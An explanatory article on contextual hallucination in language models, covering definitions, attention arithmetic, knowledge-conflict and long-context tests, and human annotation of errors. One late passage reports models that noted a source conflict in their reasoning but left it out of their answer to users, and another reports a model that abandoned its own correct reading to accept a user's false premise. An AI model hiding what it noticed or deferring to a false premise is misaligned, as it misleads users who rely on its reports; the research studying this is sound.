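# Contextual hallucination in language models: how it is measured and whether changes to attention reduce it

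## What contextual hallucination is and how a model reads its context

A contextual hallucination is a claim by a language model that contradicts, or is not supported by, the text it was given to work from. For example, a model might add a casualty figure that is missing from the news report it is summarizing, or get a contract's notice period wrong even though the contract was in the request. Researchers have studied such errors since the late 2010s, first in machine translation and summarization, and measure them by having human annotators or a second model check outputs against the source. One proposed explanation is that the model's attention, the mechanism through which it draws on the text, falls partly on the wrong words. Several groups have built new architectures based on that idea, including the Differential Transformer.

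### Four outputs about one passage

Suppose a user pastes the following passage into a request and asks for a summary.

> The Forth Bridge carries trains across the Firth of Forth, west of Edinburgh. It opened in 1909. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it.

The passage contains one mistake: the bridge opened in 1890. Here are four sentences that a model might produce.

| Output | Does the passage support it? | Is it true? |
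|---|---|---|
| The bridge carries trains. | yes | yes |
| The bridge opened in 1909. | yes | no |
| The bridge is a steel structure. | no | yes |
| Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the bridge. | no | no |

The passage is the *context*, the text that the user or the surrounding software supplies with the request. The detail about steel comes from the model's *parametric knowledge*, which is what it learned in training and holds in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Faithfulness*, also called grounding, is the degree to which the context supports an output, whether or not the context is true. The sentence about 1909 is therefore faithful even though it is false. *Factuality* is the degree to which an output is true of the world. The sentence about steel is factual but unfaithful, because the context does not support it.

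A *contextual hallucination* is a claim that the context contradicts or does not support, in a task that asks the model to rely on the context. Both the steel and Brunel qualify. The year 1909 does not, because the model reproduced the passage correctly and the error is in the passage itself. If the model had written 1890, that would also have been a contextual hallucination, even though it corrects the passage. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is factually true but contradicts the document. Researchers call such a disagreement between context and parametric knowledge a *knowledge conflict*.

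A *parametric hallucination* is a false claim about the world that the model produces from knowledge stored in its parameters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The request contained no text from which the model could have determined the date. Parametric and contextual hallucinations can look identical in the output, and telling them apart requires experiments that control what the context contains.

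Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on what the task asks for. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given the sentence that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination, but a researcher who tests general knowledge might not. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose that evaluators specify what counts as true, which part of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those settings. For contextual hallucination, the context determines what counts as true and takes precedence over every other source.

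Their definition is in one respect narrower than the usual one in summarization. A claim can be true, false or unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations. Judged only against the passage, the steel sentence would presumably be unknown, so it would not count.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Most of the literature uses an older pair of terms, *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*, whose meaning has shifted enough to cause confusion. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace the word hallucination to computer vision, where it referred to useful invented detail, such as that added when sharpening a low-resolution image. Translation researchers later used it for output unrelated to the source sentence. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, then distinguished intrinsic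 from extrinsic hallucination in summaries.

They sorted errors by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents terms from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that the document does not contain. They give examples from summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office, but nothing in it confirms that he had been mayor. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", and "Nigel" is extrinsic because the article does not contain that name.

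Later surveys kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefined them by how a claim relates to the source. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, call an error intrinsic if the source contradicts it and extrinsic if the source is neutral about it. Ji and colleagues use nearly the same wording, which is now standard. For example, if the source gives 2019 as the year an Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source doesn't mention, the error is extrinsic.

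The two tests usually agree, though not on Maynez and colleagues' own examples. "Nigel Goldsmith" looks like a contradiction of an article about Zac Goldsmith, which would make it intrinsic under the later wording. The article neither confirms nor rules out the claim about Khan, which would make that claim extrinsic. It can also be hard to tell whether a source contradicts a claim or just doesn't address it. Huang and colleagues illustrate extrinsic error with a summary in which an earthquake kills at least seven people, yet their source mentions that there were no immediate reports of injuries. These distinctions matter little when counting contextual hallucinations, since both kinds belong in the total.

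Newer papers use these terms differently. Bang and colleagues redefine an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic hallucination as anything the input contradicts or fails to support. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for what contradicts the training data or external reality, and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) also uses it for failures of stored knowledge.

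| Usage | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | misrepresents material in the source (contextual) | adds material from outside the source (contextual) |
| Ji and colleagues | the source contradicts it (contextual) | the source cannot verify it (contextual) |
| Bang and colleagues | inconsistent with the input (contextual) | inconsistent with the training data (roughly parametric) |

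The correspondence is only rough because Bang and colleagues do not count a false claim as a hallucination if it agrees with the training data. For example, a model whose training ended in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the latest Summer Games. That answer has been false since the Paris Games of 2024 and is a parametric hallucination in the sense given above, but their scheme classes it only as a failure of factuality. The older sense is also still in use. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define extrinsic errors by the source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that comparing scores across these benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods".

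OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses two other labels that come closer to the contextual and parametric pair. It calls a hallucination *closed-domain* when a model told to use only a given text adds to it, and *open-domain* when no particular text is involved. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term contextual hallucination only for cases where the context holds the correct facts and the model still gets them wrong. The broader definition also covers cases where the model is unfaithful to a passage that is itself mistaken.

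Maynez and colleagues noted that the field had no consensus on whether a true addition, such as the steel, should count as an error. They considered such additions acceptable, but their data make that view hard to apply. Annotators examined four systems' summaries of 500 articles, along with the summary sentences that BBC journalists had written. Between 73% and 79% of the systems' summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as hallucinated, as did 77% of the journalists' sentences, which often include background missing from the article. The journalists presumably knew the facts they added, but over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false.

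Those systems are long obsolete, and the additions current models make are probably true more often. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) therefore had annotators look additions up and sort them into accurate, formerly accurate and unverifiable. But a reader who has only the passage and the summary cannot tell true additions from false ones, which is a good practical reason to count both as contextual hallucinations.

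### From a passage to the next word

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The first English–German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in that first design), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the last vector to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

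The model generates its summary of the bridge passage this way, one token at a time. Most chat models use a decoder-only design, in which the passage, the instruction and the summary so far form a single sequence. The basic architecture does not mark the passage as the authority, so if the model treats it as one, that is because of training.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. Only attention moves information from one token to another, so whatever the passage contributes to the next word of the summary has to come through attention. Attention is therefore an obvious place to look for the cause of contextual hallucination. The feed-forward networks are also a candidate, because what they supply can override the right information from the passage.

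A single unit of attention is a *head*. For each token it computes three short vectors, using matrices that training has adjusted. The *query* represents what kind of information would help at this position. The *key* represents what a token offers for matching against queries. The *value* is the information that the token passes on when there is a match. Vaswani and colleagues' formula for the whole operation is

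softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all tokens, stacked into matrices, and d is the number of entries in a key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which serves as a matching score. Dot products tend to grow with d (if the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the product has variance d). Large scores push softmax into a region where training makes little progress, so the formula divides by √d. Softmax then turns each token's scores into weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. The head's output is the average of the values under those weights.

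### One head over four tokens

Suppose the context is "opened 1909" and the request is "year:", which makes four tokens if "1909" counts as one. The model is about to produce the token after the colon, so it uses the colon's query. Let that query be (2, 0, 2, 0), so d is 4 and √d is 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.11 | (1, 0) |
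| 1909 | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 8 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.83 | (0, 1) |
| year | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.04 | (1, 0) |
| : | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | (0, 0) |

The exponentials add up to 65.71, and dividing 54.60 by that sum gives "1909" its *attention weight* of 0.83. The output is 0.11 × (1, 0) + 0.83 × (0, 1) + 0.04 × (1, 0) + 0.02 × (0, 0), or (0.15, 0.83). Most of the output is the 0.83 from "1909", and the 0.15 comes from "opened" and "year".

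The colon's own key does not match the query at all, but the colon still gets 2% of the weight because e raised to any finite power is greater than zero. A head therefore gives every visible token some weight. Softmax weights also always sum to 1, so the head distributes the full amount even when no token is relevant. Tokens later in the sequence get a weight of exactly zero because the model masks them by setting their scores to minus infinity, which prevents it from using them.

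The leftover weight hardly matters in a sequence of four tokens. But if the context gains a thousand more tokens, each as poor a match as the colon, the sum of exponentials rises to about 1,066 and the weight on "1909" drops from 83% to 5%. This is why *attention noise*, the weight that falls on tokens irrelevant to the task, is a concern. Differential attention is meant to reduce it by subtracting one set of softmax weights from another.

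The arithmetic does not prove that models have this problem. Training can make a head score good matches higher, and a scaled score of about 8.5 instead of 4 would restore the 83%. A token's influence also depends on its value, not just its weight. The colon's value in the example is (0, 0), so its 2% weight slightly reduces the weight on the other tokens and adds nothing to the output.

A real model has many attention heads. The first transformer had eight in each attention block. Each head had its own matrices, and the block joined their outputs. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the small model that Chuang and colleagues studied, has 1,024 heads across its 32 layers. With so many heads, one that attends to the wrong tokens doesn't necessarily change the output.

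### What the feed-forward layers and training add

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) write in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that the feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. They found that these layers behave like a store of patterns from the training text. For example, one unit responds to phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a", and raises the probability that the next word is "while". A useful first approximation is that attention handles the context and the feed-forward layers handle memory, but the survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) also lists a rival hypothesis that attention matters more for stored knowledge.

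Training usually has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. This produces a *base model*, which continues documents. A plausible continuation of a news story often contains new facts, so this stage does not generally train the model to use only facts already in the text. In the second stage, developers train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, or on human ratings of its outputs. This produces an *instruction-tuned* model, which follows requests such as "summarize this".

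Fine-tuning, the second stage, can change faithfulness a great deal without any change to the attention mechanism. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) compared GPT-3, a base model, with InstructGPT models fine-tuned from it. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, GPT-3 made things up in 41% of cases and the InstructGPT models in 21%. Researchers comparing two architectures therefore have to keep the training the same, or they may mistake an effect of fine-tuning for an effect of the architecture.

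### Tasks that depend on faithfulness

People who read a summary usually haven't read the source, so they can't easily notice invented details. Ji and colleagues mention a summary of a patient's information form, where an invented detail could put the patient at risk. Document question answering has the same weakness. Someone who asks for the notice period in a particular contract needs the period in that contract, not the one that contracts usually contain.

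Retrieval-augmented generation extends this to questions that come without a document. A search system finds relevant passages and places them in the context, and the model answers from them. Developers use it partly because parametric knowledge is unreliable for rare facts. Kalai and colleagues' analysis implies that a base model should get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once. Retrieval can supply the missing date, but the model still has to use it. Chuang and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-7B-Chat 1,000 news articles to summarize and 2,655 questions with documents to answer from. They used GPT-4o as the judge, and it accepted 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat dates from 2023 and was small even then, so these figures don't show how well current systems perform.

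## How errors about the text differ from errors of memory

A model that has the right passage in its context can still make at least six kinds of error, only some of which come from its memory.

A model may override the passage with a remembered answer. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, give the example of a passage in which the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. Asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model answered Germany. A model may also answer a question when the text doesn't contain the answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, gave Llama2-7B a single passage unrelated to the question and let it reply that it was uncertain. It gave that reply 1.4% of the time.

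Other errors occur when a model misreads the text it was given. It can miss information because of its position in a long context. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of school maths problems at the end of a 64,000-token context and 8% in the middle. A model can also be distracted by another passage, which in that study often meant giving the answer to a different problem in the context. Or it can find the right passage and attach a detail to the wrong person, date or thing. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), Perez gave models a list of facts about a neighbourhood, and the smallest ones reported the figure for parking as the number of convenience stores. They also added plausible details that were not in the list, such as a grocery store "8.2 km away".

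### Four controls on one item

A single wrong answer rarely shows which failure produced it. Researchers therefore change one thing about the item at a time and see how the answer moves. Take a corrected version of the passage about the Forth Bridge, with one more date in it:

> The Forth Bridge carries trains across the Firth of Forth, west of Edinburgh. Work on it began in 1882. It opened in 1890.

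In one example, a model is given a passage that says a famous bridge opened in 1890. It is asked what year the bridge opened according to the passage, and it may reply that the passage does not give the year. The model will answer 1890 whether it reads the passage or ignores it and recalls the year from memory, so tests built on famous facts are a poor way to measure reading.

Asking the question without the passage shows what the model answers from memory. Changing 1890 to 1909 makes the passage contradict that memory, so the answer shows which of the two the model used. Deleting the last sentence removes the answer from the passage. In the remaining control, the passage describes an invented Sallan Bridge, on which work began in 1871 and which opened in 1878. This checks that the model can read a fact it has not memorized, because a model that reliably answers 1878 must have got the year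 from the passage.

| Without the passage | 1890 changed to 1909 | Last sentence deleted | Invented bridge | What the pattern shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 1909 | not given | 1878 | The model knows the year but relies on the passage |
| 1890 | 1890 | 1890 | 1878 | It can read, but memory overrides the passage |
| 1890 | 1909 | 1890 | 1878 | It follows the passage and fills gaps from memory |
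| 1887 | 1909 | 1887 | 1878 | It fills gaps from a false memory |
| 1890 | 1909 | 1903 | 1878 | It fills gaps with invented detail |
| 1890 | 1882 | 1882 | 1871 | It attaches the wrong date to the opening |

The two kinds of hallucination overlap in the row with 1887. The year is a parametric hallucination when the model gives it without the passage, and both parametric and contextual when the model attributes it to the passage. In the bottom row, the model also fails on the invented bridge, so memory cannot be the cause. An experimenter could move that passage within a long context, or surround it with passages about other bridges, to see whether position or distractors make the error more common.

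Each cell of the table should be a rate over many runs and many items, because models don't always answer consistently. Xie and colleagues asked models questions without any context, had them write out relevant information from memory, and then gave them that text back as evidence. GPT-4 changed its answer in 3.9% of cases on one dataset and Vicuna-33B in 16.6%, so a single answer given without context is weak evidence of a firm memory. Perez ran every question ten times and found that the same model could reject a false claim in one run and accept it in the next.

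Deleting the decisive sentence is an imperfect test, because a model might decline to answer for reasons unrelated to the text, such as general caution. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) addresses this by using statements that do not settle the question, for instance because they are hypothetical. The statements come in three versions: one agrees with the model's memory, one contradicts it, and one is about imaginary things. A model that relies only on the text should decline equally often on all three. If it declines less often when the statement agrees with its memory, then memory is influencing its answers.

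### When the passage and memory disagree

Longpre and colleagues ran the first large test of the false-fact control. They took questions whose answer was a name, date or number, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same type. They then looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly before the change. Their measure is the *memorization ratio*,

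M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of cases in which the model still gives the original answer and p_s the share in which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original 20 times in 100, the substitute 60 times and something else 20 times, the ratio is 20/80, or 25%. Answers of the last kind drop out of the formula, although many of them are hallucinations too. One model read that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" and answered "the oiled bird".

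The models were versions of T5, an early Google transformer, which the researchers had trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. On questions whose answers also occurred in the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% in the largest (11 billion). Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on test questions with familiar answers, with no change to the architecture. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also reported low ratios, below 3.6% on one dataset and below 8.5% on another, for models trained to read many passages at once.

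Xie and colleagues suspected that the altered passages were part of the problem. Swapping one name can make a text incoherent. For example, a passage might call London the capital of the USA but still place the Washington Monument there. They had ChatGPT write coherent false passages instead. When given two of these passages and no others, the eight models they tested kept their remembered answer in only 2% to 16% of cases on PopQA, a set of questions about named entities. GPT-4 did so in 8.9% of cases.

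They also report a strong "confirmation bias" when one passage supports the remembered answer and another contradicts it. Their results only partly support this. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT kept its remembered answer less than half the time (43%), while GPT-4 kept its answer 65% of the time. With two passages on each side, all eight models kept their remembered answers more than half the time (54% to 76%).

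In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, each paired with a document containing the answer, and altered that answer by varying amounts. One document gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. Without the document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. With it, GPT-4o answered 30, and it answered 45 when the document's figure was changed to 45, but when the figure was changed to 300 it answered 20 again. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, both followed it about 90% of the time. Models also followed the document more often when they had assigned their own answer a low probability.

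*FaithEval*, by Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), extended the tests to about 4,900 items of three types. Some contexts lack the answer, some contradict themselves, and some contradict common knowledge, such as the title's claim that the moon is made of marshmallows. The unanswerable items apply the deletion control on a large scale.

Newer models sometimes follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training, and sometimes do not. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models. They kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, and had another model write a credible document supporting a wrong answer. The models chose the document's answer in most cases, except on FaithEval's items, where they mostly kept to their original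 answers, presumably because the falsehoods are so obvious. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that rely on knowledge from training fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible but false context contradicted that knowledge.

These results suggest that answering from memory despite the text is no longer the main problem when a model has one coherent document. But the problem may persist where it does the most harm. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context affects models' answers least for facts that change over time or are in dispute, and changing facts are a major reason for retrieving documents.

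The most careful recent use of invented facts is *MemoReason*, by Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026). They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten versions of every text with invented names, numbers and dates. Rules kept each version consistent, so that events stayed in order and parts still summed to their totals. All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented versions when the answer depended on the replaced details and required some reasoning. Across all questions, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 95.7% on the real texts and 92.3% on the invented ones.

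Tighidet and colleagues then checked whether the wrong answers were the real-world ones. They were in only 1.0% to 3.2% of failures on reasoning questions, and in at most 1.0% on questions that just required finding a stated fact. So familiarity helps models understand a text, but when they fail on an unfamiliar one, they seldom give the real-world answer. This does not show that memory rarely overrides the text in general, because a text about an invented space programme contains little that would prompt a model to recall Apollo. Accuracy was lowest when the researchers replaced about half of the details and partly recovered when they replaced all of them, which suggests that familiar names next to altered facts do interfere.

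MemoReason also includes questions that the text does not answer. Familiarity made no consistent difference on these questions, as a few models declined to answer slightly more often on the invented texts and others slightly less. Reasoning before answering did not remove the gap between real and invented texts. The version of OLMo-3 7B trained to reason step by step scored 15.0 points higher than the ordinary version on reasoning questions about real texts and 12.6 points higher on invented ones, so its gap was wider.

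### Position and distractors

Conflict tests mostly use short contexts. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models several documents and varied which one contained the answer. Accuracy was often highest when the relevant document came first or last and dropped considerably when it was in the middle, a pattern now called *lost in the middle*. Hiding one fact (a "needle") at different depths of a long text became a standard test.

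Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning. They placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of other text. When that text consisted of similar problems with worked solutions, moving the problem from the end to the middle reduced the accuracy of the small Qwen 2.5-7B from 90% to 4% at 8,000 tokens. MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points at 8,000 tokens and 88 at 64,000. Later models did much better. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4 points and Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 lost nothing, though MiMo-V2.5-Pro still lost 32. Each condition had 50 problems, so a difference of 4 points is two problems, and only the large drops are very informative.

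The weakness persisted in all four newer models, which lost between 16 and 56 points when the surrounding problems came without solutions. However, the task is unusual because the buried item is the question itself, so a model has to work out which of many problems to solve. Someone who asks about a long contract does not usually hide the question inside it, so the results probably overstate how often a model would miss a clause.

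These results help separate the effect of position from that of distraction. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought accuracy at 8,000 tokens to within 4 points of its normal level for all nine models, so the models could do the sums. Adding the second copy in the middle left Qwen's accuracy at 4%. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers for problems in the middle matched the answer to another problem in the context, compared with 22% for problems at the end. A model that loses track of the right place evidently tends to pick up something similar nearby, and a test that varies only position would not reveal this.

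Irrelevant text can also mislead a model in a short context. Xie and colleagues found that when given one unrelated passage, ChatGPT said it was uncertain 72% of the time, whereas Llama2-7B almost always gave an irrelevant answer. Even when relevant passages were present, Llama2-7B gave irrelevant answers 2.6% of the time with one unrelated passage and 13.1% of the time with three. When Wu and colleagues added four documents to each question, overall accuracy fell, but so did the tendency to repeat a false document.

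Some newer tests make the distractors nearly identical to the target. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes one such test, MRCR, in which the user makes the same request several times in a long conversation and the model must reproduce one particular reply. *Differential Transformer* tests whether models can retrieve several hidden facts at once, which is demanding in the same way.

*Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes models' weakness on material in the middle of the input mainly to what the training tasks reward. Some tasks reward recalling material from anywhere in the input and others reward recalling the latest material, and training on both produced the weakness. The study found that architecture also matters, because attention sinks, early tokens that collect attention whatever they contain, favour the start of the text. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual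 Pre-training* (2026) reports that further training on long texts reduced the weakness in Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Comparisons of architectures on middle positions therefore need models trained on the same data. The weakness does not appear in every task, since *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) tested lists of up to ten instructions and found no consistent disadvantage for those in the middle.

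### Sorting claims by source and correctness

Most of these tests score one short answer. Perez's benchmark, from September 2026, applies the distinction between text and memory to every claim in a longer response. Software computes a brief about the area within walking distance of a point in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi, with figures such as the number of residents and a count of each type of shop. The model must treat the brief as its source of truth and may use general knowledge only where the brief doesn't cover the topic.

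Each claim gets two labels, one for whether the brief alone could have produced it and one for whether it is correct. If the Paris brief lists 79 restaurants, "over 90 restaurants" is a misreading of the brief. The remark that the area is in the Marais comes from outside the brief and is true. A claim about three nearby metro stations, on which the brief has no information, counts as a hallucination. Perez uses that word only for unsupported material from outside the brief, so the restaurant figure belongs to a different category, although it is a contextual hallucination in the broader sense.

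The last of three questions assumes something the brief does not support. In the Chicago version, the user praises the supermarkets within an easy walk, though the brief lists none. A model scores one point for rejecting the premise based on the brief and half a point for hedging. Each model is run ten times per city. The table gives results for five of the sixteen configurations, and all five answer without a separate reasoning step.

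| Model | From the brief, correct | From the brief, wrong | From outside, acceptable | From outside, false or unsupported | Trap score (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B | 85.9% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 0.1% | 23 |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.0% | 6.8% | 14.6% | 2.6% | 20.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 70.5% | 12.6% | 12.7% | 4.1% | 4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 65.8% | 12.6% | 16.2% | 5.4% | 2 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 38.9% | 31.0% | 15.3% | 14.8% | 4 (of 28) |

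In all sixteen configurations, misreadings of the brief outnumbered false or unsupported additions, so a checker that looked only for invented material would have missed most of the errors. The trap scores reflect another kind of failure, which has little to do with finding or understanding the text. Llama-3.1 8B stated in its earlier answers that the brief listed no supermarket, then accepted supermarkets the user mentioned in eight of ten runs. Gemma-4 scored almost six times as high as Gemma-3 at the same size, so newer training seems to matter more here than scale.

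These results have several limitations. The models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and ran in a compressed form. Claude Fable 5.1 assigned the labels and agreed with a human annotator on 85% of 2,203 claims, with the lowest agreement on the trap question. The source label also records only where a claim could have come from. A claim that central Paris is densely populated would count as drawn from the brief even if the model had learned it in training. Perez did not run the models without the brief, which would have shown how often this happened.

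### When a model corrects a false passage

If a passage says a bridge opened in 1909 when it really opened in 1890, a model that answers 1890 is right about the bridge but wrong about what the passage says. Researchers score such answers in opposite ways. Longpre and colleagues count the answer substituted into the passage as correct, so a model is marked wrong for giving the true one. Wu and colleagues count it as an error when a model follows a false document on a question it would have answered correctly without it. A model could therefore rise in one ranking and fall in the other with no change in how well it reads.

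Each way of scoring suits some tasks. A contract's notice period should come from the contract, but someone who asks for the maximum dose of a drug needs the safe figure, even if the retrieved page has a misprint. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have good reason to doubt a nonsensical passage. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, study the medical case by asking models to compare treatments using altered clinical trials. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, report that methods that make models more factual can make them less faithful to the context, so developers cannot assume that both qualities will improve together.

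Luo and colleagues ask the better question of whether the model tells the user about the conflict. In their multiple-choice test, only about a third of responses did. Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation to the user. On realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a false document, GPT-5.4 tended to do the work and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. Models flagged the least plausible false documents in nearly all responses but the most plausible in only about a quarter, and users are least likely to notice the plausible errors themselves.

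Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1909, when it actually opened in 1890. If the task is to report what the passage contains, silently correcting the year is a fault, because the reader will believe that the passage gives 1890. Repeating 1909 without comment may also do harm. The best reply says that the passage gives 1909 but the bridge opened in 1890. An automatic checker might still mark the correction as unsupported, so evaluators have to decide beforehand how to score open corrections. Anyone comparing two architectures can avoid the problem by using invented facts, which give neither model anything to correct.

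## How a response is checked against its source

Most of the tests described so far require one short answer, which software can compare with the expected one. A summary may contain twenty claims, any of which could be wrong, so a person or a second model has to check it against the source. Human labels are the standard for this work. Researchers use them to measure language models and to test the automatic checkers that replace human readers in large experiments, so mistakes in the labels affect most published hallucination rates.

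### What annotators mark

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 responses for the *RAGTruth* dataset by giving 2,965 requests to each of six models. Some requests asked an everyday question and supplied three retrieved passages. Others asked for a summary of a news article, or for an overview of a restaurant or bar based on a database record and customer reviews. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or related subjects marked every stretch of text, or *span*, that the source contradicted or did not support, and sorted the spans into four types.

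| Type | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | About 500 injured people went to Kathmandu, most of them by road | A team airlifted the 500 |
| Subtle conflict | The law bars "disparaging" trademarks | The law bars "disqualified" trademarks |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | "Amazing happy hour" | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

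In RAGTruth, two annotators labeled each response independently, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. Their consistency was 91.8% for whole responses but 78.8% for spans, so they agreed more often on whether a response contained an error than on which words were wrong. If both annotators had flagged responses at random at the dataset's overall rate of 43%, they would have agreed 51% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, 91.8% is then about 0.83.

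Some of the marked errors depend on the annotation rules. The annotators marked an error when a model read an empty field in a restaurant's record as "no". This rule accounts for 209 of the 354 spans in GPT-4's overviews but only 69 of the 384 in GPT-3.5's. Without it, GPT-4 would have had less than half as many errors as GPT-3.5, instead of about the same number. The annotators also marked additions that might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, and gave them an extra tag so that other researchers could exclude them. These additions made up 13.5% of all spans.

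### Borderline cases

A yes-or-no label works poorly for additions that most readers would accept, so *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses two more labels between *consistent* and *unwanted*. A *benign* addition is not in the passage but is acceptable, such as "Joe Biden" where the passage has only "President Biden". A *questionable* one is open to dispute, such as "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled 750 summaries that ten models wrote from 75 passages.

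The annotators' agreement, again on a scale from chance to perfect, was 0.749 with only two classes, consistent and unwanted. It fell to 0.679 with benign as a third class, and to 0.582 when questionable was the third class and benign counted as consistent. These figures are from after a round of discussion, and when annotators worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

The choice of labels also changes how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third among ten models when only unwanted errors counted, with 48% of its summaries containing them. It fell to seventh, at 83%, when benign and questionable additions counted too.

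*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) classifies sentences by where their support comes from and relies less on what a reader would tolerate. Annotators call a sentence faithful if the document alone implies it, allowing for ordinary inference. If the document isn't enough to decide, they search the web. They label the sentence *out-dependent* if it follows from the document together with a source they can cite, and *fabricated* if it has no such support. For example, an article mentions that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary credits him with six Masters titles. To connect the two, a reader has to know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket.

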